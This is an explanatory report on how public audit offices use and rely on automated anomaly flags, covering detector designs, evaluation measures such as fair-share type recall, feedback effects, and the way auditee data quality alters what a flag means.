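# Auditor reliance on automated anomaly flags in public-sector audit

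## What an anomaly flag is and where it enters a public audit

An anomaly flag is a mark or score that software puts on a transaction, account, contract or organization because it looks unusual or breaks a rule. Auditors of public money use these flags to decide where to look. A large ministry can record hundreds of thousands of payments in a year, and a team of auditors has time to check only a small share against the invoices and contracts. Auditors used to choose which payments to check mainly by sampling and experience. Software can now score every payment, but a person still decides which flags to pursue and what each one proves.

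Reliance is the weight an auditor gives to the software in making those decisions. Over-reliance is accepting the software's output when it is wrong, or leaving something unexamined because the software did not flag it. Under-reliance is discounting or ignoring the software's output when it is right.

### What a national audit office does

A national audit office, which the profession calls a supreme audit institution (SAI), audits a country's public spending. It is independent of the bodies it audits (the auditees) and sends its results to the legislature, which uses them to control the government (Genaro-Moya, López-Hernández and Godz, *Artificial Intelligence and Public Sector Auditing*, 2025). In Spain, France, Morocco and some other countries, the office also has a judicial function, mainly to recover misused money for the treasury. A mistaken finding in those countries could be held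 against a named official.

INTOSAI, the international organisation of national audit offices, divides public audit into three main types in its basic standard, *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019). Suppose a roads agency buys gravel. In a financial audit, the auditor asks whether the agency's financial statements follow the accounting rules and are free of material misstatement, so the gravel has to be recorded for the right amount, in the right year and under the right heading. In a compliance audit, the auditor asks whether the agency obeyed the laws, budget decisions and contract terms that governed the purchase. In a performance audit, the auditor asks whether the road programme is economical, efficient and effective, and may conclude that the agency needed less gravel or a better road.

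The same purchase can pass one of these audits and fail another. If the agency splits a large order in two to avoid a public tender, but records both halves correctly, the financial auditor may have nothing to correct while the compliance auditor has much to report. A false positive is a flagged item that has nothing wrong with it, so whether a flag on this purchase is a false positive depends on what the auditor is checking.

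It also depends on materiality. INTOSAI counts a matter as material if knowing about it would be likely to influence the decisions of people who use the audit report. Auditors often think of this in terms of money, but a small sum can be material because of its nature or context, such as a modest payment from a minister's office to a firm owned by the minister's brother. Software can easily compare an amount with a threshold, but auditors need professional judgment to decide whether a parliament would care about the family connection.

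Auditors are expected to exercise professional skepticism, which INTOSAI describes as professional distance and an alert, questioning attitude toward the evidence, together with openness to all views and arguments. When software flags a payment, this skepticism applies to both the auditee's account of the payment and the flag itself, though people often think of it only as distrust of the auditee. An auditor can question one closely and accept the other without enough scrutiny.

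Audit evidence is the information that supports an auditor's conclusion. It must be relevant, valid and reliable, and there must be enough of it to persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable. Auditors gather it by inspecting documents, watching work being done, asking questions, getting confirmation from outsiders, redoing calculations and comparing figures with what they would expect. A flag alone is seldom enough evidence, because a payment can differ from similar payments for an honest reason. Scoring every payment doesn't produce certainty either. People still examine only some of the scored payments, and an auditor can offer at most reasonable assurance, which INTOSAI defines as high but not absolute.

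### Three sources of flags

The rule, data match or statistical model that produces flags is the detector.

A **fixed rule** is a condition written in advance, and the software flags every item that meets it. A common rule flags any journal entry (one recorded accounting transaction, made of two or more lines posted to accounts) dated on a weekend in an office that closes at weekends. In public procurement, India's audit office looks for tenders that public bodies cancel repeatedly, as Du reports in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Auditing*, an account of a world congress of audit offices. Du lists this among uses of AI, though a count and a cut-off would be enough to produce the flag. The advantage of fixed rules is that anyone can see why an item was flagged. However, they catch only what somebody thought of beforehand, and a dishonest clerk who knows about the weekend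 rule can avoid it by dating entries on weekdays.

To find **data matches**, the software compares records and marks those that share something they should not, such as a person listed as a full-time employee in the payment files of two public bodies. The Indian office also looks for supposedly competing bidders who use the same IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. A shared address may mean that one person wrote both bids, or that two small firms rent rooms in the same building.

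With **learned scores**, a model derives the condition for a flag from data instead of a person writing it. Rivera, of Chile's audit office, distinguishes two approaches in *Machine Learning Application for SAIs*. In supervised learning, the model learns to sort new transactions from past ones that people have labelled, for example as fraudulent or not. In unsupervised learning, the model identifies items that deviate markedly from the rest, without using labels. A posting might score high because its account, its amount and the clerk who entered it rarely occur together, even if each is common on its own. According to Du, Britain's National Audit Office uses machine learning models of some kind to analyse fraud risk in its financial audits.

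An anomaly flag marks a contract as unusual, which is a much weaker claim than saying something is wrong with it. Genaro-Moya and colleagues cite work on Slovenia's open procurement data in which anomalies rose sharply during crises, elections and the Covid-19 pandemic. A pandemic spike could consist largely of hurried but lawful buying, while a spike around an election raises more concern about impropriety. An auditor cannot distinguish between these cases using a score that measures only how unusual a contract is.

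Some newer tools mix these sources. The Bulgarian audit office has tested ODIS, a system that uses a language model to read tender documents and flag possible breaches of procurement law (Fakti.bg, *The Bulgarian National Audit Office to introduce AI in procurement audits*). The law's rules are fixed, but the model learned how to read the documents, so an auditor who disagrees with a flag may have to check the model's reading as well as the rule.

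Flags enter an audit at more than one stage. During planning, when auditors assess risks and choose what to examine, a flag may apply to a whole body or programme. Rivera suggests using anomaly detection this way, to prioritise areas where performance departs from the expected pattern. Once the audit is under way, flags apply to single payments, contracts or journal entries. An error at the planning stage is probably harder to discover, because nobody examines the accounts of a body that the office decided not to audit.

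### One payment, from the ledger to a finding

In an invented example, a regional roads agency's ledger for the year holds 412,000 journal entries. One records a payment of €48,600 to a gravel supplier, posted on a Saturday in December. By law, the agency must hold an open tender for any purchase above €50,000.

Auditors can begin to trust the software too much as soon as the agency exports its ledger and the audit office loads the file. If the export lacks March, the software will score the other eleven months and return a list of flags that looks complete. An auditor who first compares the file's totals with the published accounts would notice the gap.

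The detectors then flag 1,900 of the 412,000 entries. The weekend rule flags the gravel payment. The data match against the agency's payroll finds no match, and the learned score rates the payment as ordinary because the agency buys gravel in similar amounts all year.

The team has a review budget of 60, meaning it has time to examine 60 flagged entries, so 1,840 will go unexamined however good the detectors are. If the team takes the 60 highest learned scores, it drops the gravel payment, and the model's scores alone determine what gets examined. Experience can also lead the team to miss an entry that matters. Suppose every weekend flag last year turned out to be a clerk catching up on paperwork. The team might sensibly give the rule less weight, but if it skips weekend flags altogether, it will under-rely on the one that was right. An auditor who assumes the 410,100 unflagged entries are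 clean is over-relying on the software without having looked at a single flag, and of all the mistakes in the case, this is the least likely to leave a trace in the working papers.

One auditor picks the gravel payment and asks for the order, the delivery note, the invoice and the name of the person who approved it. Researchers call a concrete step taken because of a warning sign a skeptical action. The agency's manager explains that a storm washed out a road, the crew needed gravel at once, and the accounts clerk came in on Saturday to pay for it.

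If the documents confirm this, with a properly signed emergency order and a delivery note from the day after the storm, the auditor dismisses the flag as a false positive and records why. INTOSAI wants audit files detailed enough for an experienced auditor new to the case to follow the work and the reasoning behind significant judgments. Without a recorded reason for the dismissal, a reviewer cannot tell whether the auditor checked the flag carefully.

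Or perhaps the delivery note carries an order number that the auditor also finds on a second invoice, for €47,900, which the agency paid the previous Tuesday. The two payments total €96,500 for one order, nearly twice the limit above which the law requires a tender. No detector flagged the Tuesday payment. The Saturday date was the only reason anyone looked, and it had nothing to do with the offence. The flag led the auditor to the right file, and she found the problem by reading it. If she had accepted the storm story without asking for the delivery note, on the grounds that the system always flags weekends, she would have dismissed a useful flag.

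At this point she has a preliminary finding. INTOSAI has auditors discuss such findings with the auditee to confirm they are valid, and the agency might still produce a supply contract, properly tendered two years earlier, that covers both deliveries. If it cannot, the office has a compliance finding. The sum is small compared with a roads budget, but the auditor may judge it material because avoiding a tender is serious by its nature. The evidence for the finding is the two invoices, the shared order number, the tender limit and the missing tender. If she wrote instead that the system had identified an irregular payment, she would be relying on the software for a conclusion that a weekend date cannot support.

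Audit offices generally leave the final decision on a flag to people. In Bulgaria, according to Fakti.bg, only the auditors determine whether a departure that ODIS marks is a violation. Such a rule establishes who is responsible for the decision, but it does not ensure that they decide independently, since an auditor who confirms nearly everything the tool suggests would still comply.

### How common the tools are

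Heyaca and Pallotta (2026) wrote the best recent survey of the field, the OECD's *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit*, drawing on consultations with 15 institutions across 14 countries and the European Union. They found that experiments were spreading but adoption was still at an early stage, with a gap between pilot projects and operational use at scale. Anomaly detection is one of the emerging uses they reviewed, along with document processing, knowledge management and risk prediction.

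Digital Watch's *OECD finds audit institutions are building AI capacity but struggling to scale* reports that 67% of the 15 institutions have a formal AI strategy, 80% have internal guidelines or policies, and 87% (13 institutions) have at least one AI tool in production. The 87% does not measure how many offices rely on anomaly flags in their daily work, so it can be this high even if that reliance is still at an early stage. It covers AI tools of any sort, and the uses in the paper include drafting, summarising and translating. Many of the tools are also small or still in testing.

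A survey of AI could also miss an office that has used weekend rules and payroll matches for years, because neither needs AI. The OECD finding is therefore best read as evidence about learned scores and other AI tools, and as a weak guide to flags in general.

Surveys of audit offices' intentions give a much more optimistic picture. More than 60 offices answered a questionnaire from Egypt's audit office for the congress that Du describes; 92% believed that AI can improve audit results and 90% were planning to bring it into their work. These figures reflect hopes and plans, and the offices that answered may be keener than the rest. Heads of offices describe a current position closer to the OECD's findings. Dimitar Glavchev, who leads the Bulgarian office, told a meeting of OECD audit heads in May 2026 that such systems were still at the pilot stage in most member countries, according to 24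 Chasa's *Главчев пред ОИСР*. His own office expects to begin actively using ODIS in 2027. Cyprus's auditor-general was still describing a tool to raise red flags as a plan when he presented his 2027 budget, according to Cyprus Mail's *Audit Office to use AI to speed up investigations* (2026).

Heyaca and Pallotta attribute the slow progress to fragmented data systems, a shortage of technical staff and governance rules that are still being developed. Rivera adds reluctance to change and departments that don't share their data. Because progress has been slow, few national audit offices can have many years of records on how their auditors respond to learned scores, and most of what researchers know about that response comes from experiments.

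## How detectors rank transactions and what the ranking misses

In the roads agency example, a team that read only the 60 transactions with the highest learned scores would have missed the gravel payment. The detector calculates these scores from a table of numbers. Whoever builds it decides how to turn the ledger's fields into numbers and what to count as unusual, and these two decisions largely determine which kinds of error an auditor will see.

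### From ledger to ranked list

A ledger export has one row for each posting, a single line of a journal entry. Some fields, such as the amount and the days between an invoice and its payment, are already numbers, and the software only has to rescale them so that euros don't outweigh days. Accounts, tax codes and user names are labels. Account 4930 is not meaningfully bigger than account 1000, so a detector that treated the codes as quantities would produce nonsense.

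The common remedy is one-hot encoding, which gives each account its own column. A posting gets a 1 in the column for the account it used and a 0 in the others, so an agency with 300 accounts needs 300 columns instead of one. Frequency encoding is more compact. It replaces each code with a measure of how often the code appears, so two accounts used equally often get the same value. An embedding represents each code as a short list of numbers that a neural network learns during training.

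The detector then gives every row a score, with higher scores for more unusual rows. Researchers mostly use unsupervised detectors because auditors seldom have past entries reliably labelled as wrong. The detector scores a mistyped date the same way as a falsified one, so both can score equally high. If the team reviews whole journal entries, the software can give each entry the score of its most unusual line. It then sorts the list by score, and the auditor reads from the top until the review budget runs out. Researchers write this budget as k, so the agency's team had k = 60.

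Some tools flag every transaction above a fixed score instead of ranking them. Someone still has to choose which flags to review, because a threshold can easily produce more than the team has time for.

### Three ways to score a posting

A nearest-neighbour detector (kNN) scores a posting by its distance from the postings most like it, for example the distance to the fifth closest. If the agency pays for gravel all year in amounts between €20,000 and €60,000, the €48,600 payment has many close neighbours and scores low. A €2 million payment on the same account would have none nearby and would score high. The method is good at finding extreme values but can miss duplicates. If someone enters the same payment six times with every field identical, the fifth closest neighbour of each posting is an exact copy at distance zero, so all six get the lowest possible score.

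Per-field rarity detectors score how rare a posting's value is in each column, then combine the scores. The Histogram-Based Outlier Score (HBOS) sorts a column's values into bins and gives higher scores to values in bins with few entries. ECOD gives higher scores to values near the ends of a column's range, where few others lie. The arithmetic is simple enough to check by hand. However, because these detectors treat each column separately, when a familiar clerk posts to a familiar account for the first time, the new combination does not raise the score.

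An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to copy its input through a narrow middle layer. Suppose each posting has 401 columns and the middle layer holds only three numbers. The network can't pass everything through, so during training it learns patterns that let it rebuild most postings well, such as a certain kind of invoice nearly always going to a certain account. Postings that fit none of these patterns come out distorted. Each posting's score is its reconstruction error, which is the squared difference between the original and the copy, averaged across all columns. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older statistical method, also summarises the data by a few main patterns and gives high scores to postings that depart from them.

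In *Detection of Anomalies in Large-Scale Accounting Data using Deep Autoencoder Networks*, Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues (2017) applied autoencoders to journal entries. They added 95 and 100 artificial anomalies to two real company ledgers of 307,457 and 172,990 lines, respectively. About half were global anomalies, with a value that occurred nowhere else in the ledger. The rest were local anomalies, which combined ordinary values in a way that no real entry did. Auditors told the researchers that global anomalies are often errors. Local anomalies carry a higher risk of fraud, since people who commit fraud try to make their entries look routine.

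Their score combined two parts:

$AS = \alpha \times RE + (1 - \alpha) \times AP$

Here RE is the reconstruction error and AP measures how common the posting's individual values are, both rescaled from 0 to 1. With α at 0.3, a flagged posting with a high total score tends to be an odd combination of common values. Schreyer and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.4 to separate local anomalies from global ones.

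The comparison included only networks that caught every planted anomaly, and it measured how many other lines each one flagged. In the larger ledger, the shallowest network flagged 19,233 lines. The deepest, with 17 hidden layers, flagged 482, about one in five of them planted. In the smaller ledger, the deepest network flagged 1,080 lines, about one in eleven of them planted. This test was easier than a real audit, because nobody can select a network for catching every anomaly without knowing where the anomalies are. Some of the other flagged lines were still useful, including postings to the wrong account and rental payments that differed slightly from the usual ones.

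Much of the later work kept this design and changed the model. *Detection of Accounting Anomalies in the Latent Space* (Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up, used a variant called an adversarial autoencoder, partly to make flagged entries easier to interpret. Researchers typically planted a few kinds of anomaly in one organisation's data and judged the whole ranking with a single number, but an auditor reads only the top of the ranking and needs to know what kinds of problem are in it.

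### Ninety-eight hits, nearly all alike

Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, a preprint from October 2026, examined exactly that. They obtained one year's ledger from each of four clients of DATEV, a German accounting software company. The ledgers ranged from 3,461 to 279,975 postings. In the main experiment the researchers altered 1.5% of the postings in each ledger, using five types of anomaly:

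- an extreme amount
- an extremely long payment period
- an account that appears nowhere else in the ledger
- a contra account (the account on the other side of the transaction) that appears nowhere else
- a pair of accounts that are each in regular use but never together

They then ran nine unsupervised detectors and repeated the experiment five times with different random placements. They fixed the detectors' settings in advance because an auditor has no labels to tune them with.

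On the largest ledger, PCA, an autoencoder and a variational autoencoder (a variant that adds randomness in the middle layer) each ranked an average of 98 planted anomalies among the first 100 postings. A random ordering would have placed one or two there. But on average, at least 95.8 of the 98 were postings to an account that appears nowhere else. Only 336 of the 4,200 anomalies planted in that ledger were of this type, while 1,680 were extreme amounts.

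The cause is the encoding. One-hot encoding gives an account used once its own column, with a single 1 and 279,974 zeros. Patterns learned from the rest of the ledger don't predict that 1, so the posting ranks at the top. The researchers encoded contra accounts by frequency instead, with separate columns only for the twenty most common. A contra account that appeared only once therefore had no column of its own, and no detector found many of these anomalies. The best detection rate on any of the four ledgers was 15%, on a ledger with only four planted. The two anomalies are nearly the same, since each is a code that nobody had used before, but the choice of encoding largely determined whether an auditor would be alerted to them.

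The 98 hits are also of doubtful value to an audit team, because counting how often each account appears would have revealed the same postings without a model.

### Counting types as well as hits

The usual measure for a review list is precision at k, the share of the first k items that are truly anomalous. It is 0.98 for the list just described. Gronewald and colleagues add two other measures. One is type coverage, the number of anomaly types that appear at least once among the first k items. It shows how many types reach the auditor, but counts a type the same whether it appears once or fifty times.

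Fair-share type recall takes account of depth too. It gives each type an equal share of the review budget, and a type with too few anomalies to fill its share passes the remainder on to the others. The resulting share is the type's cap. The measure counts a type's hits up to its cap, divides by the cap and averages over the types:

$FSR@k = \sum_t w_t \frac{\min(f_t, c_t)}{c_t}$

In this formula, f is the number of hits of type t in the list, c is the cap, and w is the weight of type t. The researchers gave all types equal weight.

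The paper's worked example has a budget of 100 reviews and four types with 10, 30, 200 and 400 anomalies. An equal share would be 25 reviews each, but the smallest type has only 10 anomalies, so its cap is 10. The remaining 90 reviews are split equally among the other three types, giving each a cap of 30, which the type with 30 anomalies can just fill. A list that uses all 100 reviews on the largest type fills one of the four caps and scores 0.25, while a list that fills every cap scores 1. The table adds an invented third list that falls in between.

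| | Anomalies in ledger | Cap | Hits, one-type list | Hits, balanced list | Hits, mixed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Type 2 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 200 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 45 |
| Type 4 | 400 | 30 | 100 | 30 | 50 |
| Precision at 100 | | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Type coverage | | | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Fair-share type recall | | | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.625 |

On three of the four company ledgers, the detector with the most hits did not have the highest fair-share type recall.

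| Postings in ledger | Planted anomalies | Most hits in first 100 | Its fair-share type recall | Highest fair-share type recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,461 | 52 | kNN, 40 | 0.57 | Variational autoencoder, 0.65 |
| 5,080 | 76 | kNN, 29 | 0.29 | Autoencoder, 0.38 |
| 17,505 | 263 | kNN, 42 | 0.31 to 0.32 | kNN, 0.31 to 0.32 |
| 279,975 | 4,200 | PCA and both autoencoders, 98 | at most 0.226 | kNN, 0.284 to 0.344 |

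The change helped the autoencoders on the two smallest ledgers, because they found the unused accounts that kNN mostly missed. It hurt them on the largest ledger, where they found little besides unused accounts and kNN ranked above them with a third as many hits. An office that chose its detector from a trial on one ledger could easily choose the wrong one for the next.

The result on the largest ledger is weaker than the others. The researchers kept only rounded averages over five runs, so kNN's score in a single run could be lower than the range in the table. The ordering also depends on weighting all types equally. When they drew 300 random sets of weights, with each type counting for between half and twice its equal share, the change of leader held in 91% and 89% of draws on the two smallest ledgers but only 63% on the largest. An auditor who thinks postings to unused accounts are the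 main fraud risk at a client could reasonably prefer the list with 98 hits.

### Rare entries that are lawful, and errors that look ordinary

The same preprint includes tests on a public synthetic ledger covering two years of a fictional garden-tool trading company. The ledger has 102,429 journal entries, and the program that generated it marked 850 of them as anomalous, in eight types. The detectors did much worse here. An autoencoder with embeddings placed an average of 40 anomalies in its top 100 entries, kNN placed 17, and none of the other seven placed more than 11.

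The top of the lists was instead mostly rent, wages and utilities. For five of the nine detectors, at least 96 of the first 100 results were legitimate entries on rarely used accounts. A company buys and sells stock thousands of times a year but pays its rent perhaps a dozen times, so a detector based on rarity ranks the rent as more anomalous. Public bodies also make many legitimate but infrequent payments, such as an annual grant or a legal settlement, and such a detector could well rank these first too.

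A longer list changes which detector looks best. Among the top 1,000 entries, kNN had the most hits, 215, and covered six of the eight types. HBOS had only 67 hits but covered seven. To see every type, an auditor would have to read 1,103 entries with ECOD, 1,386 with HBOS and 4,641 with kNN. The wide coverage of the rarity methods is of little use to a team that can review only a few hundred entries, because their first 250 contained only two types.

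The last type that kNN found, at entry 4,641 of its ranking, was the cross-linked clearing, a payment entry whose reference points to an unrelated transaction. The ledger contains 20 of them. As a check, the researchers trained a supervised model on the correct labels, and even this model placed none of the 20 in its first 1,000 entries. Each of these entries looks ordinary on its own because the error lies in its relation to another entry, and all the detectors scored one row at a time. When the researchers later compared each clearing entry with the entry it referenced, counting differences in user, item and amount, all 20 ranked in the first 1,000.

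The split gravel order is the same kind of problem, since only the order number connected the two payments. A detector that scores each row separately would have no basis for flagging either payment, however well it was trained. Gronewald and colleagues advise auditors to keep rule-based tests on chains of documents until the data given to detectors includes columns that link entries.

### When the model learns from the auditor

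When auditors follow up a flag, they judge whether the entry was a problem, and the detector could use these judgments as labels. Gronewald and colleagues tried this with a simulated auditor who reviewed 100 entries in four rounds of 25 and always judged correctly.

The first round used the list from the autoencoder with embeddings. After each round, the researchers retrained a second model, DeepSAD, on all the labels so far. DeepSAD represents each entry as a point and learns to pull unlabelled and normal entries toward a common centre while pushing known anomalies away from it. An entry's new score is its distance from the centre, and the next 25 reviews go to the entries with the highest scores.

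On the public ledger, 100 reviews with feedback found an average of 68.3 anomalies over three runs, compared with 40.0 for the original list. The number of types found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0. A control that retrained the model in the same way but withheld the auditor's labels found 40.3 anomalies of 3.3 types, so the labels accounted for the extra anomalies but brought in no new types.

Once an auditor confirms one anomaly, similar entries move up the ranking, she confirms those too, and the next round contains still more of them. In one run, 60 of the 71 anomalies found were payments through a shadow bank account, a type that already had 18 entries in the original top 100. In another, 58 of 64 were unusually high amounts. In the remaining run, high amounts fell from 46 to 9 as shadow bank entries replaced them. The auditor never saw a suspicious weekend posting, a delayed entry, a high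 cash payment or a cross-linked clearing in any run, so she could never label one for the model.

To the auditor, the tool would seem to be improving, because she would find 9 anomalies in the first 25 reviews and 23 in the third batch. This rising success rate would not reflect the four types of anomaly that never reached her, though in most settings it would be a sensible reason to trust a tool.

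Feedback also raised the number of hits on all four company ledgers, from about 27 to 76 on the largest. The researchers had not kept the types of the entries reviewed in those ledgers, so the evidence for the narrowing comes only from three runs with one synthetic ledger. A real auditor would also get some judgments wrong, and the experiment does not show how those errors would affect a model.

### How far the ledger experiments reach

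All the anomalies in this work are artificial. In the company ledgers, the researchers created them by changing one or two fields in real postings. This gives a clean test, but it isn't how a dishonest official would commit fraud. Real errors in those ledgers counted as normal entries because nobody had identified them, so the detectors' true precision may be somewhat higher than reported. The exports contained no times of day, descriptions or links between payments and invoices, and a detector that had them might find more.

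The public ledger is not fully independent evidence either, because Gronewald helped create it, as disclosed in the preprint, and it comes from his research group. Some results on the company ledgers also did not repeat when a second analyst ran the detectors. Results for kNN, PCA and the other simple methods matched an earlier run exactly, but the three neural networks matched in fewer than half of the compared results. The share of a given anomaly type that they found differed by up to 0.10 between runs.

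More important for a national audit office, the four ledgers come from private clients and hold no budget appropriations or tender limits, so they may not resemble public ledgers. *Unsupervised Outlier Detection in Audit Analytics* (Li, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025) applied similar unsupervised methods to US federal spending data, and *Machine Learning Applied in Government Audit with Focus on Financial Statement* (Coelho, Marreiros and Maia, 2025) reviewed five years of publications on government audit. But the type-by-type test of review lists has so far covered only company accounts. The reasons behind its results, such as the effect of encoding and the limits of scoring one row at a time, should apply to any ledger, though the exact numbers will probably differ.

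### Combining fixed rules with learned scores

If detectors miss things that rules catch, an office might run both. *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data* (Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of doing so. The paper was posted in September 2026, but its references show that work on it had begun by July 2024.

The researchers generated 51,076 journal entries for one year of a fictional garden-tool company and planted 573 anomalies. They then applied four rule tests of the kind auditors already use, which flagged the 1,000 largest amounts, cash payments above €1,500, entries made ten or more days after the document date, and entries made at weekends or outside working hours. The most successful learned model was an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate each entry from all the others, with unusual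 entries needing fewer splits.

The first combination flagged an entry only if both the rules and the model did. In the second, the researchers added the results of the rule tests to the data as extra columns, and the model then scored every entry. The last column below follows from their counts.

| Method | Planted anomalies found | Missed | False positives | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
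| Rules alone | 573 | 0 | 10,019 | 5% |
| Isolation forest alone | 554 | 19 | 5,546 | 9% |
| Flagged by both | 554 | 19 | 1,214 | 31% |
| Rule results as extra columns | 573 | 0 | 1,881 | 23% |

The paper reports precision of 0.66 and 0.62 for the two combinations. Each figure averages the precision for flagged entries with the precision for unflagged ones, which is close to 1 because nearly all entries are normal. An auditor who checked the flagged entries would find something wrong in about a quarter to a third of them.

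That is still a large improvement on one in twenty, and adding the rule results as columns lost none of the planted anomalies. But the researchers had planted every anomaly among entries that the rules would flag, so the rules were certain to score perfectly, and the experiment could not show whether a model finds what the rules miss. The design also makes requiring both flags look better than it would in a real ledger, where that requirement would exclude any error outside the rule lists, however high its learned score.

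The gains also depended heavily on the model. With an autoencoder, requiring both flags left only 55 false positives but missed 435 of the 573 anomalies. Even with the isolation forest, well over a thousand entries remained to read. A team with time to read only 60 would have a shorter list but still wouldn't know which entries to read first.

Ranking the entries that a rule flags may help more. On the public ledger, Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev used learned scores to rank the 16,493 entries flagged by a test for weekends and odd hours, 2.5% of which were anomalous. The best detector's top 100 included 23 anomalies, about nine times as many as an auditor would expect to find by picking 100 entries from the list at random.

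Language models are the most recent candidates for the learned part. In *AuditCopilot*, Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2025) gave several of them journal entries as text, along with summary statistics for the ledger and the result from an isolation forest, and asked for a decision and a short explanation. On 5,000 synthetic entries with 50 anomalies, the rule tests produced 942 false positives and the isolation forest 169, and neither missed an anomaly. The best language model, Mistral 8B, produced 12 false positives and missed two anomalies. But three of the six language models produced more false positives than the isolation forest, one of them 711, so the paper's claim that language models consistently outperform the older methods is too strong. The models tested were mostly small, and stronger ones have appeared since.

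Kadir and colleagues also tested a real company ledger, where one model, Gemma-7B, went from 32 false positives to 1,973 when they removed the isolation forest's result from its instructions. Much of the model's apparent skill came from that older detector. No one knew which entries in the ledger were truly wrong, so they used the rule tests to label them. A "false positive" there is an entry that the model flagged and the rules did not, which could include an error that the rules missed.

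## How auditee data quality changes what a flag means

The synthetic ledgers in these experiments are cleaner than the real ones. In the public garden-tool ledger, every line records the delay between a document and its posting, and only 0.5% of lines repeat an earlier line exactly. In the four company ledgers that Gronewald and colleagues used, between 5.3% and 8.9% of postings had no payment period, and between 3.9% and 19.8% repeated an earlier posting in all ten fields the detectors read. All four ledgers came from one software company. A national audit office may collect data from hundreds of bodies with different systems and habits, so it can expect wider variation.

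A data fault can make a sound entry look unusual, which produces a false positive. It can also make a wrong entry look ordinary or remove it from the file, so that no flag appears. Many faults can have either effect, depending on how the people who prepare the data handle them.

### Faults that hide errors

A detector cannot score entries that are missing from the file. An export can omit a month, entries posted by hand after the year end, or one of an agency's two accounting systems. In 2020-21, orders in the maintenance system of ONGC, India's state oil company, came to ₹992 million, while the company's total maintenance spending was ₹12.8 billion. A detector that scored only those orders would have covered less than 8% of the spending. *Integrating AI and Machine Learning Technique in IT Audit* (Shukla and Mukherjee, 2026) takes the case from a 2024 report by India's audit office, where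 both authors work.

Blank fields are harder to notice. A detector needs a value in every column, so whoever prepares the data has to decide how to represent blanks. Gronewald and colleagues filled each missing payment period with an estimate and added a column to mark the gap. Suppose the roads agency takes 300 days to pay an invoice, nobody records the invoice date, and the software fills in the usual 30 days. The late payment now looks routine. If the software instead treats a blank as its own category, and blanks are rare, the entry moves toward the top of the list. Schreyer and colleagues saw something like this in real company data, where their autoencoder flagged some entries with no currency recorded.

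At ONGC, 97.86% of asset numbers were blank in the system's master data, the standing records that transactions refer to. The warranty field was blank in every record, so auditors could not have used it in a data match to find repairs that ONGC paid for while the equipment was still under warranty. Only about one record in 47 had an asset number, so a detector that looks for rare values could rank those properly completed records as the most anomalous.

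*SleuthBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can find statistical patterns hidden in tables, describes disguised missing data, in which missing values appear as ordinary-looking codes that the documentation does not explain. For example, a clerk who doesn't know a supplier's number might type 999. If enough clerks do this, supplier 999 looks like the agency's biggest supplier, the anomaly tool scores payments to it as routine, and a search for blank fields doesn't find the missing numbers.

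When systems don't share identifiers, the checks that fail are mainly data matches. The Indian navy's stores system was poorly connected to its dockyards and ships and contained duplicate vendor codes, according to Shukla. If the roads agency's gravel supplier had two codes, the payments of €48,600 and €47,900 would appear to go to different firms, and a rule that adds up purchases by supplier would miss the split order. Matching on names instead produces false positives, since two different people called Maria Silva can legitimately be on two payrolls.

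Sometimes the office can't get the second database. OECD's *Strengthening Analytics in Mexico's Supreme Audit Institution* describes an office whose agreement to receive federal treasury data ended in December 2020 and had not been replaced by March 2022. Two of its own departments kept some databases with the same structure but different information in the fields, and officials said regulations barred one team from seeing the other's data.

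Free-text fields cause both kinds of trouble. Clerks may write "gravel", "grvl A12" and "storm repair" for similar purchases. If the software treats each description as a category, thousands of harmless entries look unique. The easy remedy is to drop the field. In their test of combining rules with learned scores, Gronewald and colleagues deleted both the description and the reference number before running the models. In a ledger where clerks type the order number into the description, deleting these fields could remove the only link between the two gravel payments.

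An error that affects every record is probably the hardest for a detector to find. For nearly two decades, the navy's stores system used a formula with an algebraic mistake to calculate how much to buy, and the results covered three to six years' consumption. A detector that compared orders with one another would have treated the oversized orders as normal and might have flagged a correct one. The auditors found the mistake in the formula itself, and the navy has since revised the formula. Shukla warns that a model trained on the old records could repeat the overbuying in its forecasts.

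### Faults that create false positives

When a ministry changes its account codes, gravel purchases that were posted to account 4930 may now be posted to account 61200. If the change comes in December, the new accounts look rare because the year's file contains only a few weeks of postings to them. If the model was trained on last year's ledger, none of the new codes were in its training data. A detector that ranks rare or new accounts highly will then fill the top of its list with routine purchases, and an account that someone opened to hide payments will be one of hundreds of new codes.

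A table that converts old codes to new ones solves most of this problem, but the auditor has to know that the codes changed. Changes in how a body works are harder to adjust for. Schreyer and colleagues found that some of the real entries their network flagged reflected changes in business processes.

Duplicates need more care because a repeated row can mean that the agency paid an invoice twice, that the export recorded one payment twice, or that two separate payments look the same. The company exports lacked times and descriptions, so two bus fares of the same amount could look identical. In one ledger, 19.8% of postings were repeats. A simple rule for double payments would flag them all, but that percentage doesn't show how many were wrong. Deleting the repeats before running the detector removes the false positives but also hides any real double payments.

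### The same number of errors, very different flags

Suppose two auditees, A and B, each have 100,000 entries, 200 of them wrong, and the audit office runs the same detector on both with the same threshold. A keeps good records. B has blank fields, two sets of supplier codes and a change of accounts late in the year, so the detector catches fewer of B's wrong entries and flags more of its correct ones.

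| | Auditee A | Auditee B |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong entries | 200 | 200 |
| Share of wrong entries flagged (recall) | 80% | 60% |
| Share of sound entries flagged | 1% | 5% |
| True flags | 160 | 120 |
| False positives | 998 | 4,990 |
| All flags | 1,158 | 5,110 |
| Precision | 13.8% | 2.3% |
| Wrong entries left unflagged | 40 | 80 |

A flag is right about one time in seven at A and one time in 43 at B. Even A's flags are mostly false positives, because sound entries outnumber wrong ones by 499 to 1. The share of entries that are wrong before anyone looks at a flag is the base rate, here 0.2%. If b is the base rate, r is recall and f is the share of sound entries that the detector flags, then:

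$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$

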